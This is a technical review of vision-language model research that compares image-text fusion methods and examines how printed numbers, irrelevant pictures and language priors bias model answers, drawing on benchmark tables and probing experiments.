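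For the third difference, the researchers replaced every second text-attention layer with a cross-attention layer instead of adding layers. For the fourth, they passed the image vectors through the language model's feed-forward layers, which transform each vector separately. This improved scores on charts, documents and other text in images by about 2.5 points but lowered the score on general questions by 0.9 points. It also raised memory use during training by about three quarters.

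For the main comparison, Böhle and colleagues started from Helium1, a text-only language model with 2 billion parameters, and the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL. They trained the language model, any added layers and the last four blocks of the encoder for 40,000 steps on the same public data.

| Benchmark | Subject | Token insertion | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Charts | 80.0 | 75.9 |
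| InfographicVQA | Infographics | 55.3 | 51.8 |
| DocVQA | Documents | 87.2 | 85.8 |
| OCRBench (out of 1,000) | Reading text | 745 | 722 |
| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 74.4 | 73.8 |
| RealWorldQA | Everyday scenes | 59.6 | 58.0 |
| AI2D | Diagrams | 64.6 | 66.2 |
| GQA | Objects and their relations | 54.0 | 54.3 |
| MME (points) | General visual skills | 1,676 | 1,731 |

Cross-attention scored 1.5% lower on average than token insertion. It scored clearly lower on charts and infographics but slightly higher on the last three benchmarks. This agrees with the result for Idefics2, where token insertion scored 2.2 points higher after LoRA had adapted the pretrained parts.

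Training made a much larger difference than the fusion method. The 8-billion-parameter mPLUG-Owl3 also uses cross-attention and scored 55.9 on DocVQA. The new cross-attention model scored 85.8 with a quarter of the parameters. That is a difference of 30 points between two cross-attention models, compared with 1.4 points between the two fusion methods under the same training. Someone comparing mPLUG-Owl3 with the new token-insertion model could easily have blamed cross-attention for the 31-point gap.

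In a second experiment, Böhle and colleagues converted an existing token-insertion model, Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters, to cross-attention. They trained only the new layers and the last four encoder blocks, for 25,000 steps. The average score fell by 6.8%, and the score on InfographicVQA fell from 75.1 to 57.4. This comparison is less even than the first because Alibaba had trained the language model, which stayed frozen, to work with inserted image vectors, while the new layers had only a short training run.

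All the benchmarks in both papers measure capability. Almost all their questions are about the picture, so a model that uses the picture more tends to score higher. They don't measure how well a model ignores an irrelevant picture. The two Helium1 models would be well suited to a test of this because they have the same encoder, language model and training data. The version with a shared softmax would also be useful because it performs about as well as ordinary cross-attention. A difference in susceptibility between the two would suggest that competition between image and text itself affects how easily a model is swayed.

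### How Meta built Llama 3.2 Vision

Meta released Llama 3.2 Vision in September 2024, with 11 or 90 billion parameters. According to the company's announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), its developers added an adapter made of cross-attention layers to the text-only Llama 3.1. They trained the adapter and the image encoder on pairs of images and texts but left the language model's parameters unchanged, so that it would keep all its text-only abilities and developers using Llama 3.1 could switch to the new model.

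Graphcore Research's *Llama 3.2 Vision*, an independent walk-through of the smaller model, explains that the image enters through eight cross-attention layers. These sit at regular intervals among the language model's 32 original layers, starting after the third. The model fits each image into up to four square tiles, and the encoder divides each tile into 1,600 patches, so text tokens can attend to up to 6,400 image vectors. Each vector combines the encoder's final output with the outputs of five of its earlier layers.

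*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes Meta's earlier versions of this design, explains that encoders trained to match images with captions tend to lose fine detail about where things are. The design uses several layers because the earlier ones restore some of that detail. The developers kept training the encoder because this improved performance, especially at recognising text.

The paper also reports that, unusually, the developers trained the adapter with the pretrained language model, then replaced that model with its instruction-tuned version and froze it again before instruction tuning. Instruction tuning and preference tuning changed only the vision side, so anything the model learned about how to respond when an image is present had to come from changes to the encoder and the adapter.

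This later training took less than half a percent of the total GPU hours. Meta's documentation page for *Llama 3.2 11B Vision* lists 245,000 GPU hours for training on 6 billion image-text pairs and 1,120 for instruction and preference tuning combined.

### Does this design shield text decisions from irrelevant images?

The *shielding hypothesis* is that Llama 3.2's design keeps irrelevant pictures from affecting its decisions about text. One would expect this because the image can't take attention weight away from the text, it enters at only eight points, and the other 32 layers learned to answer from text alone. Llama's defection rate was unchanged with kind and selfish pictures, as the hypothesis would predict.

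Freezing the language layers guarantees that the model behaves like Llama 3.1 when there is no image, but not when there is one. With an image, the adapter alters the text vectors that the frozen layers receive, and those layers may respond in ways they weren't trained to. Training also did little to teach the adapter to leave the text vectors unchanged when the image doesn't help, because most of the training images were paired with related text, where using the image helps to predict the words.

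The connection also cannot simply be weak, because the 8-billion-parameter version in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* scored 84.4 on DocVQA, which requires a great deal of detail from the image. To protect the model from irrelevant images, the cross-attention layers would have to let that detail through for questions about documents and block it for questions that need only text. Meta describes no gate in these layers that could do this. The model's weights are public, so researchers could measure how much each of the eight layers adds to the text vectors when the picture is irrelevant.

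Results from other tests also count against the hypothesis. Random noise and misleading emoji both made Llama 3.2 clearly less accurate on the sentiment task, which needs only the text and is therefore where a shield should work. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, adding any picture seems to have made Llama defect less.

The 28-point drop that misleading words caused in the 90-billion-parameter version is weaker evidence. The questions in that test were about the photograph itself, so the result shows that misleading words can affect a model that uses cross-attention, but not that an unrelated picture can sway its decision about text. The drop was also within the range for the LLaVA models, which use token insertion and lost between 14 and 59 points.

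mPLUG-Owl3 provides another check, because it also uses cross-attention and Yoshida and colleagues tested it on the same language tasks. Its design differs from Llama's in several ways.

| | Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | mPLUG-Owl3 |
|---|---|---|
| Where text reads from the image | Eight added layers | Four existing layers, alongside attention to the text |
| How image and text combine | The layer adds its output to the text vector | A gate that depends on the text divides the weight |
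| Language model | Llama 3.1, frozen | Qwen2, frozen in the first stage and then trained |
| Vision encoder | Meta's own, trained to match images with text | SigLIP |

Compared with text alone, misleading images lowered mPLUG-Owl3's accuracy by 3.0 points on the sentiment task and 3.8 on the factual questions, the smallest losses of the four models. Llama 3.2 lost more than Qwen2.5-VL on both tasks. Since mPLUG-Owl3 and Llama 3.2 both use cross-attention and Qwen2.5-VL uses token insertion, knowing the fusion method would not have helped to predict this order.

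The comparison also counts against the idea that freezing a language model protects it. mPLUG-Owl3 was steadier than Llama, even though Llama's language model stayed frozen and mPLUG-Owl3's did not. mPLUG-Owl3's text-dependent gate might be the reason, but the gate can't have been fully closed, since even random noise changed the model's accuracy on the sentiment task. With noise instead of text alone as the baseline, the misleading emoji lowered mPLUG-Owl3's accuracy by 8.9 points, more than it lowered Llama 3.2's or Qwen2.5-VL's. Recording the gate's values during the task would show how much of the image it let through.

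mPLUG-Owl3 and Qwen2.5-VL allow a somewhat closer comparison because their language models belong to the same family. Swapping the guiding image for the misleading one changed mPLUG-Owl3's accuracy by 10.9 points on sentiment and 10.2 on the factual questions, compared with 12.2 and 14.4 for Qwen2.5-VL. This is consistent with cross-attention being mildly protective, but the models also differ in their encoders and training data.

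Llama 3.2 is even harder to match with another model. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists how Llama 3.2 differs from LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, two token-insertion models. All three have different encoders, and the two token-insertion models use Qwen language models instead of Llama.

The hypothesis might still hold in a narrower form, in which cross-attention blocks only content that is distantly related to the answer. The emoji would then affect the answer, but the pictures of kindness would not. Running the prisoner's dilemma on the two Helium1 models would test this, provided both could recognise the behavior in the pictures.

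### An older test of how much models rely on the image

No controlled comparison of visual bias under the two fusion methods seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The closest study, *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?* (Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott, 2021), instead measures how much models rely on a relevant image. It tested five small models that fill in missing words in captions. All five started from the same text model, BERT, and trained on the same captioned images with the same objectives.

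Three of the models are *single-stream*, meaning one network processes image and text together, much as in token insertion. The other two, ViLBERT and LXMERT, are *dual-stream*. They first process image and text separately and then let them interact, which is closer to cross-attention.

Frank and colleagues hid a phrase in each caption, such as the words for a person in the photograph, and measured how well the models predicted it. They then replaced all the image vectors with a single average vector, which carries no information about the particular photograph. The prediction error rose by up to 25%. Without the photograph, the models did worse than a version of BERT trained on the same captions without images, so they had come to depend on the picture.

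Removing the image affected ViLBERT the most and VisualBERT, a single-stream model, the least. If separate processing shielded the text, ViLBERT should have been among the least affected. But the results do not divide consistently by design, since VL-BERT, another single-stream model, behaved unlike the rest for reasons Frank and colleagues could not explain. The designs also differ from today's models. In ViLBERT, for example, information flows in both directions between text and image, whereas Llama 3.2's image vectors never change in response to the text.

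Relying on a relevant photograph is also not a fault, because the photograph shows what the missing phrase describes and a good model should do worse without it. Replacing it with a photograph from a different caption would have come closer to measuring susceptibility, because the image would have contained specific but wrong information. The same substitution would work on models that generate text.

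## Numbers written on images and what they do inside five models

The comparisons of cross-attention and token insertion recorded only the models' answers. In May 2026, Shalankin published an experiment that also measured internal activations. Six vision-language models rated the visual appeal of street photographs that had a rating such as "8/10" printed on them. The printed number shifted every model's scores. Qwen3-VL-8B often repeated it, while the scores of Gemma 4 E4B, a small model from Google, shifted much less. The number was still easy to recover from Gemma 4's activations, so its resistance is unlikely to come from failing to detect the number.

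### The same photograph with six different ratings

Shalankin made 4,200 marked images by printing "Rate this image as X/10" on six copies of each of 700 street panoramas, with X set to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. The prompt asked for a score from 0 to 10 for visual appeal and did not mention the printed text. Psychologists call the influence of an irrelevant number on an estimate *anchoring*.

Every photograph appears with every number, and the rest of the printed sentence stays the same. So if a model gives higher scores when the number is 8 than when it is 2, the printed number caused the difference, not the photographs or the mere presence of text.

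The main measure is eta squared, the share of the variance in a model's scores that the printed number accounts for. The table also gives the average distance between a model's scores for marked and unmarked photographs, and the correlation between the printed number and the score.

| Model | Eta squared | Average shift (points) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.77 | 2.42 | 0.79 |
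| Gemma 3 4B, MiniCPM-V-4, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3.5-4B | 0.37 to 0.63 | 1.36 to 2.24 | 0.53 to 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

Shalankin counts five architectural families among these models, but they come from only three developers, with three Qwen models and two Gemmas.

When Qwen3-VL-8B answered without reasoning first, it gave exactly the printed number for all 700 photographs marked 2, whatever they showed, and did the same for 4, 6 and 8. A printed 8 raised its average score by 3.37 points, from about 4.6 for unmarked photographs to 8. A printed 0 lowered the average to about 0.6, which is close to copying but not exact. Models sometimes copy numbers from the prompt too. In *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), a test of how well models judge the slant of a surface, Moondream repeated the example value in its instructions.

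The same models come first and last on all three measures, but the order in between differs. One model has an eta squared of 0.63 and an average shift of 1.36 points, while another has 0.44 and 1.60. This can happen because eta squared also depends on how much a model's scores vary from photograph to photograph. Suppose a printed 2 lowers two models' scores by 1 point and a printed 8 raises them by 1 point. If the first model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 across photographs, its eta squared is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. If the second model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, its eta squared is 1/(1 + 0.04) = 0.96, although the printed numbers shifted both models' scores equally. *Anchored, Not Graded* found that models' numerical answers tend to cluster on a few values, so differences of this kind are likely.

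Temperature also affects the measure. Five models ran at temperature 0, but Qwen3.5-4B ran at 0.7, the setting its developer recommends. The added randomness increases the total variance, which would tend to lower that model's eta squared.

### An instruction, an opinion or a bare number

"Rate this image as 8/10" is an instruction, so a model that answers 8 might be following it. Shalankin tried four versions on Qwen3-VL-4B, MiniCPM-V-4 and Gemma 4 to see whether the wording mattered.

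| Printed text | Result |
|---|---|
| "Rate this image as X/10" | Shifted scores in all three models |
| "Score: X/10" | Strongest effect; Qwen3-VL-4B copied the number 8 every time |
| "Another person rated this X/10" | Generally the weakest effect |
| "X/10" | No significant effect on Gemma 4 |

The strongest version, "Score: 8/10", contains no instruction, so following instructions can't be the whole explanation. It looks like an answer to the question in the prompt, so a model could take it for a rating that somebody has already given, much as the models tested by Lim and Lee may have taken a filled-in bubble for somebody's choice.

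Shalankin concludes that susceptibility is a property of the model, because the images, numbers and procedure were the same for all six models. But the size of the effect also depended on the wording. A printed 2 lowered Gemma 4's scores by 0.57 points when it was labelled "Score" and by 0.28 when it was presented as another person's opinion. The number alone had no measurable effect. The ranking therefore holds for one sentence printed on street scenes and might change with another.

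Step-by-step reasoning did not remove the effect. Shalankin tested three models with and without it, and all six numbers significantly shifted the models' scores in both conditions. Reasoning did make scores steadier for photographs without text, where a change in the experimental set-up moved the average score by 0.70 points without reasoning and by only 0.03 with it. But in Ong's prisoner's dilemma, reasoning nearly eliminated the gap between Pixtral's responses to kind and selfish pictures. The tasks may explain the difference, since a printed rating looks like evidence about the score, whereas a picture of a kind person gives no information about payoffs.

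### How large is the effect compared with blurring the photograph?

These photographs have no human ratings, so the scores might have had little to do with the scenes. To check, Shalankin blurred or compressed the unmarked photographs and had Qwen3-VL-4B score them again. The heaviest blur left them nearly unrecognisable and lowered the average score by 2.15 points, so the model's scores evidently do depend on the picture. Moderate compression raised the scores by about 0.6 to 0.7 points, which is harder to explain.

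Printed numbers shifted scores by an average of 2.09 points, about as much as severe degradation of the photographs did. That is a large effect for a few printed words that leave the scene in full view. According to Shalankin, the numbers shifted scores 2.5 times as much as severe degradation, but this ratio uses an average shift of 0.85 points for the degraded photographs. That average must include much milder changes, because the heaviest blur alone shifted scores by at least 2.15 points.

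### Three measurements inside the models

Shalankin then examined the activations of five models, leaving out Qwen3-VL-8B, the most susceptible. The measurements use one vector of 2,560 numbers per image from each layer of the language model.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that tries to recover a piece of information from such a vector. Shalankin's first probe learned one set of weights $\mathbf{w}_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each printed number $k$, and chose the number with the highest value of

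$$\mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_k$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the vector. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. A separate probe predicted the model's appeal score for unmarked photographs. Its success is given as $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that it predicts.

The last measurement compares the vector for a marked photograph, $\mathbf{h}_m$, with the vector for the same photograph unmarked, $\mathbf{h}_u$. Their *cosine similarity* is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

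$$\cos(\mathbf{h}_m, \mathbf{h}_u) = \frac{\mathbf{h}_m \cdot \mathbf{h}_u}{\lVert \mathbf{h}_m \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{h}_u \rVert}$$

| Model | Number first readable (layer) | Number probe levels off (layer) | Best layer for predicting the score | Similarity of marked and unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6 | 12 | 29 ($R^2$ = 0.91) | 0.994 at layer 2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12 | 34 | 34 (0.85) | 0.983 at layer 1, 0.999 at layer 15 |
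| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 12 | 20 (0.69) | 0.933 at layer 1, then falling |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 7 | 14 | 21 (0.85) | 0.87 at layer 6, 0.10 at layer 7, 0.85 at layer 35 |
| MiniCPM-V-4 | 4 | 12 | 16 (0.81) | Rises to 0.939 at layer 31 |

"Readable" means an accuracy above 95%, except for MiniCPM at layer 4, where it was 93.8%. Gemma 3's probe was already right 98.3% of the time at layer 12, and the remaining layers added less than 2 points, although its accuracy seems to level off very late.

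The number probe shows that all five models contain the information needed to tell the printed numbers apart. It is close to a manipulation check, but weaker than asking the model what the text says, because a probe could distinguish six visual patterns even if the model did not treat them as numbers. Shalankin acknowledges this and points out that at least half of the probe's mistakes in the middle layers were between neighbouring values such as 4 and 6, compared with a third if the mistakes were random. This suggests that the models represent the order of the numbers, although some neighbours, such as 6 and 8, also look alike.

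As with the leg counts that Zhou and colleagues recovered, a probe can't show whether the model uses the information it finds.

**The score probe** predicts the rating a model gives, not how appealing people find the scene. Shalankin reports that in all five models, the number probe levels off at a different layer from the one that best predicts the score. The table shows this for only four, because in Gemma 3 both are layer 34. Shalankin suggests that the models may take a partial shortcut, with the number available before they have finished assessing the scene. Gemma 4 has the longest gap between the two layers, at 17 compared with 8 or fewer in the others, but it is the least susceptible model, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a longer gap encouraged the shortcut.

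Cosine similarity measures how much the printed text changes the vector overall, but a small change can still matter. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a similarity of 0.9998, yet a later layer that uses only the second number would get opposite inputs. Something like this must happen in Gemma 3, because its marked and unmarked vectors have a similarity of 0.999 at layer 15, so they differ by only about 4% of their length, yet the probe could already identify the number almost perfectly three layers earlier.

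Shalankin calls a similarity above 0.95 "fusion" of text and image. A high value in the first layers might instead mean that the text has hardly affected the vector yet. A useful baseline would be the similarity between two different unmarked photographs in the same model. If that also reaches 0.98, a value of 0.98 is weak evidence about the effect of the printed text.

### Internal patterns against behaviour

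The two Gemmas are the only models in the table with early similarity above 0.95, but only Gemma 4 has low susceptibility to the printed number. Its eta squared is 0.18, while every other model, including Gemma 3, is at 0.37 or above. This is evidence against the idea that early similarity protects a model.

Shalankin names Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5-4B as the most resistant models, yet their similarity patterns differ. Qwen3.5's marked and unmarked vectors are most alike at the first layer and then move apart. How soon the number becomes readable doesn't seem to matter either, since Gemma 4 reaches 99% at layer 6, before Gemma 3 or either of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen models passes 95%.

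Shalankin describes the results as a causal account linking susceptibility to what happens inside the models. The experiment supports a causal claim about the effect of the printed number on the scores, because the number was what varied. The internal measurements, however, only record activations. An experimenter would have to change a particular layer or direction and see whether the scores change to show that it carries the influence.

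### Removing the text from a model's activations

Such interventions exist for reading text in images. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, ran five models on photographs containing signs, labels and screens, and on copies with the text painted over. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gives the change that the text makes. They then used principal component analysis to find the few directions, $\mathbf{p}_1$ to $\mathbf{p}_N$, along which this change varies most, and removed them from the activations while the model was answering:

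$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{p}_i)\,\mathbf{p}_i$$

If a model's reading depends on these directions at some layer, removing them there should make it read worse. The table shows where removing them lowered accuracy the most in four of the models, and by how many percentage points.

| Model | Text in everyday scenes | Mixed reading test | Infographics |
|---|---|---|---|
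| Qwen3-VL-4B | Layer 18 (69.6) | Layer 30 (30.8) | Layer 4 (22.0) |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Layer 26 (62.4) | Layer 26 (20.0) | Layer 26 (72.0) |
| Phi-4 | Layer 8 (44.3) | Layer 1 (4.0) | Layer 10 (18.0) |
| InternVL3.5-4B | Layer 2 (75.3) | Layer 2 (69.0) | Layer 17 (29.0) |

As a control, Steinberg and Gal painted over random areas without text and removed the directions obtained from those images. Accuracy fell by only 0.1 points, so the damage was specific to text. In the fifth model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the most sensitive layer was 17, where removing the text directions lowered accuracy from 92% to 42%.

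Steinberg and Gal attribute the differences in depth to how the image enters the language model. Qwen3-VL feeds features from several depths of its vision encoder into the first three layers of the language model, while Phi-4 and InternVL3.5 insert all image features at the input. The two larger Qwen models' results on scenes fit this explanation. But on infographics, Qwen3-VL-4B was most sensitive at layer 4 and InternVL3.5 at layer 17, the opposite order. So the critical layer depends on the type of image as well as the model.

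Both experiments used Qwen3-VL-4B. Shalankin's probe could identify the printed number from layer 7, but Steinberg and Gal found that reading text in scenes depended most on layers 16 to 20. A probe can therefore succeed many layers before the layers where an intervention has the most effect.

The experiments also differ in how concentrated the text information appears to be. The leading direction accounts for up to 72.9% of the variance in Steinberg and Gal's data and 12% to 25% in Shalankin's. Shalankin takes the lower figures as confirmation that being influenced by text differs from reading it. But Steinberg and Gal analysed the change caused by the text, while Shalankin analysed whole activations, which also reflect the rest of the photograph. This difference in method alone could produce the gap, as Shalankin notes elsewhere in the paper.

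Steinberg and Gal measured whether models could still read text, not whether the text swayed a judgement. Applying their method to Shalankin's marked photographs would test the link between the two. If removing the text directions returned the scores to those for the unmarked photographs, the number would be influencing the scores through those directions.

The removal would also have to leave scores for unmarked photographs unchanged, which may be difficult. In InternVL3.5, removing a single direction at layer 2 lowered accuracy on spatial-relation questions from 69% to 25%, so it damaged much more than the model's ability to read.

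Disabling the attention heads that read text in images has a similar problem, because it might change an appeal score by weakening the model's perception of the street. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) identified such heads and confirmed their role by masking them. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) found that, in four models, these heads also carry the meaning of parts of the image that contain no text. Changing the activations they read from affected the models' descriptions of pictures.

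### Does hybrid attention protect Gemma 4?

Shalankin suggests that Gemma 4's attention may contribute to its resistance. Most of its layers are *local*, so each position can attend only to the 512 most recent positions. Every sixth layer is *global* and can attend to the whole input. This might limit how often the printed number can influence the answer.

Gemma 3 is a problem for this idea because it mixes local and global layers in nearly the same way, yet its eta squared is at least twice Gemma 4's. Google's *Gemma explained* describes repeating blocks of five local layers and one global layer, with a window of 1,024 positions. If attention makes the difference, the cause would have to be the shorter window or some other detail, not the mixture itself.

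Even the shorter window makes no difference when the visual tokens and the question together take up fewer than 512 positions, because a local layer can then reach all of them and works like a global one. Counting the tokens in Shalankin's prompts would show whether they were that short. A stronger test would train two versions of one model that differ only in the window. Shalankin did not vary the architecture, and the two Gemmas also differ in their training, so the idea that the window offers protection remains a conjecture based on one resistant model.

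Gemma models do not seem to resist anchoring in general. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) tested the much older Gemma-2B with numbers in text-only prompts. In one version of the test, raising the anchor from 10 to 65 raised the model's average answer from about 26 to 52.

Another possible explanation is that some models are more confident in their own estimates. Owusu and Feldman, in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, compared text-only versions of Llama and Qwen before and after post-training. Irrelevant numbers affected more confident models less, even when their confident answers were wrong, and post-training changed the strength of this relationship. If the same holds for images, Gemma 4 may simply have been more confident in its scores. One could check this from the probabilities it assigns to each score on the unmarked photographs, without examining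 its attention layers.

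## Models that follow prior knowledge instead of the image

The printed ratings were easy to decode from Gemma 4's activations, but its scores hardly followed them. Gemma 4 was right to disregard the ratings, but in visual ignorance, a model fails to use a visual detail that determines the correct answer. It then often gives its *language prior*, the answer it favours from text and general knowledge regardless of the image. In a 2026 test with altered pictures of familiar things, all 16 models made this mistake, including Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026. Other experiments found that in many such failures the correct answer was present inside the language model, so a weak vision encoder can't explain those cases.

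### A fourth stripe on the Adidas logo

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, edited pictures to change a well-known count, for example by giving birds a third leg or the Adidas logo a fourth stripe. They then asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five models from 2025 correctly answered every question about a set of unedited pictures. On the edited ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers gave the familiar count.

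The table gives the percentage of correct answers on this test, which is called VLMBias.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Logos | 2.0 | 2.7 | 9.1 | 7.6 | 9.3 |
| Flags | 10.4 | 13.8 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 14.6 |
| Chess pieces | 26.7 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 42.7 | 44.1 |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
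| Optical illusions | 49.8 | 54.3 | 48.6 | 50.4 | 51.3 |
| Patterned grids | 20.8 | 34.5 | 18.8 | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| Average | 16.0 | 16.6 | 13.9 | 18.5 | 20.3 |

The 17.05% average, usually quoted as counting accuracy, includes optical illusions, which are yes-or-no questions on which guessing gives 50%. Without them, the average is 11.4%.

The models have similar averages, but their results differ more on single tasks. GPT-4.1 did best on animal legs but worst overall. The three models that reason before answering (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini) did much better on chess pieces but had little or no advantage on logos and game boards.

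Vo and colleagues drew new grids in which the number of marks per cell follows a pattern, then changed one cell and asked about it. In 43% of cases, the models gave the number that the pattern predicted. The grids don't involve general knowledge, and the surrounding cells shifted the answer, so this error is closer to visual bias.

Something similar happens with the familiar subjects. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, leaving little more than the thing to be counted, accuracy rose from 17% to 38% and familiar answers fell from 76% to 35%. The background had evidently made the models more likely to give the familiar answer. But other wrong answers rose from 7% to 27%, so correct answers replaced only about half of the lost familiar ones. In some of the original errors, the models may therefore have counted poorly and guessed the familiar number.

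### Scores of 2026 models

Vo and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Grok 4 did similarly badly. No VLMBias scores for leading models released in 2026 seem to have appeared by early October. However, *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on 16 models, several of them from 2026. It used four-option multiple-choice questions about 554 pairs of pictures, such as a car with four wheels and the same car with six.

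| | Ordinary pictures (% correct) | Altered pictures (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 91.6 | 49.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 47.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Not given | 64.6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Not given | 62.1 |
| People | 98.9 | 97.5 |

Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, where knowing the familiar count is enough, but was below average on altered ones.

The rise from 17% to about 50% doesn't measure progress, because the two tests use different pictures. VLMBias mostly adds or removes one element, while Alzahrani and colleagues also made larger changes, such as giving a giraffe five heads. The multiple-choice format explains little of the difference in scores, since the models still scored 46.8% when they had to supply the number themselves.

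The models gave the familiar count in 77% of their errors on altered pictures. They gave that count in about two thirds of cases when something had been removed, compared with 22% to 36% when something had been added.

Alzahrani and colleagues ran the models without reasoning. Turning reasoning on in four of them raised accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points. Telling all 16 models that some images were altered and to count only what was visible raised it by 4.3 points. In VLMBias, accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer, then fell as it got longer still. But the models determined how long they reasoned, so accuracy may have fallen only because they reasoned longest about the hardest questions.

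The two tests gave conflicting results on model size. In VLMBias, larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL gave the familiar answer more often than smaller ones. Alzahrani and colleagues found the opposite in every series of open models they compared except Gemma 3.

### Where the correct count gets lost

Vo and colleagues trained linear probes on vision encoders to check whether the encoders miss the extra leg, and the probes recovered the number of legs with 95% accuracy. The five models in their main test are closed, so the probed encoders must belong to other models.

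Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers, called probes, on a later stage, inside the language model. Each layer had its own probe, which predicted a count from 1 to 9 using the vector at the last token of the prompt. The model computes its answer from that vector. They trained the probes on ordinary photographs from another dataset, so the probes couldn't rely on traces left by the image editor.

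Zhou and colleagues then examined the VLMBias questions on which the model gave the familiar count. A probe at some intermediate layer gave the correct count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of these cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version. In later layers, the familiar count became more probable than the correct one and remained so.

The question never mentions the extra leg, so in these cases the correct count must have come through the encoder and the connector, but the language model did not use it. In the other half of the smaller model's failures, the probes found the correct count less clearly. The encoder might be at fault, or the information might be in a form or position that the probes missed.

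The percentages may also be somewhat too high, because the correct count only had to pass 50% at one of several layers, which can happen by chance. Running the same probes on the unedited pictures would show how often they falsely detect a third leg.

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues ran the 3-billion-parameter model on both pictures in a pair. They copied the activation vector at the last prompt token from the edited picture's run into the ordinary picture's run, one layer at a time, and measured how much this raised the model's score for the edited count relative to the familiar one.

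Copying the vector just before layer 27 raised the relative score by 0.07, and copying it just after that layer's attention step raised the score by 0.23. This suggests that much of the usable information about the count reaches the last token in that attention step.

At the last layer, the increase was 0.30. Copying there always reproduces the full effect of the edited picture, because the model computes its answer from the copied vector alone. The edit therefore multiplied the odds of the correct count against the familiar one by only $e^{0.30} \approx 1.35$ on average, which is far too little to overcome a strong preference for the familiar count.

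A language prior can affect the answer even without a cue in the question. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced words such as "parrot" with "animal", accuracy hardly changed, so recognising the subject in the picture was enough to bring up the familiar count. Still, writing the subject's name on the VLMBias pictures lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points.

### Measuring the strength of the prior

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, measured the prior separately for each question. They gave five models captions with a missing word, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach". The text suggests volleyball, but the photograph shows the women playing soccer and some men playing volleyball.

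Their measure of the prior compares two probabilities that the model gives without seeing the image:

$$p_{\text{prior}} = \frac{P(\text{model's guess} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{model's guess} \mid \text{text}) + P(\text{correct word} \mid \text{text})}$$

If the model gives "volleyball" a probability of 0.6 and "soccer" 0.2, the prior is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. A second measure, *cross-modal coverage*, is the share of the relevant facts in the picture that the caption mentions. In one example, annotators listed five relevant facts, including a woman, a baby and a marker. The caption mentioned four of them, so the coverage was 0.8.

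A logistic regression over 2,839 captions related both measures to whether the model completed the caption correctly with the image present. A positive coefficient means correct answers become more likely as the measure rises.

| Model | Coverage | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.41 | −1.74 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.21 | −1.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.08 (not significant) | −1.61 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B | 1.17 | −3.01 |
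| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 1.08 | −3.71 |

The prior normally ranges from 0.5 to 1, because the model's guess is at least as probable as the correct word. If the regression used that scale, going from the weakest to the strongest prior would multiply the odds of a correct answer by $e^{-1.74/2} \approx 0.42$ for Gemma 3 4B and $e^{-3.71/2} \approx 0.16$ for the larger LLaVA model.

Part of this relationship follows from the definition. When the guess from text alone is correct, the two probabilities in the formula are the same and the prior is exactly 0.5. These captions are also the easiest to complete, so low priors would accompany correct answers even if the image had no effect. Leaving these captions out would give a better test.

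Fang and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions to test what the models had perceived. When Gemma 3 4B kept its wrong guess despite the image, it still usually recognised that soccer was in the picture (92.9% correct) and that the women were playing it (87.5%). But it was right only 16.1% of the time on questions such as "Are the women playing volleyball?", compared with 59.8% when it corrected its guess based on the image.

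Fang and colleagues conclude that ruling out misleading cues is a critical step. A simpler explanation is that the model tends to say yes, which was the correct answer to the first two kinds of question but not to the last, where it was "no". Alzahrani and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions for this reason.

When the models answered all of these questions correctly, they completed 90% to 96% of captions correctly even with a prior of 0.99 or more, only 2 to 8 percentage points less than with weaker priors. On these captions, unlike in VLMBias, models that could report what was in the picture almost always used that information.

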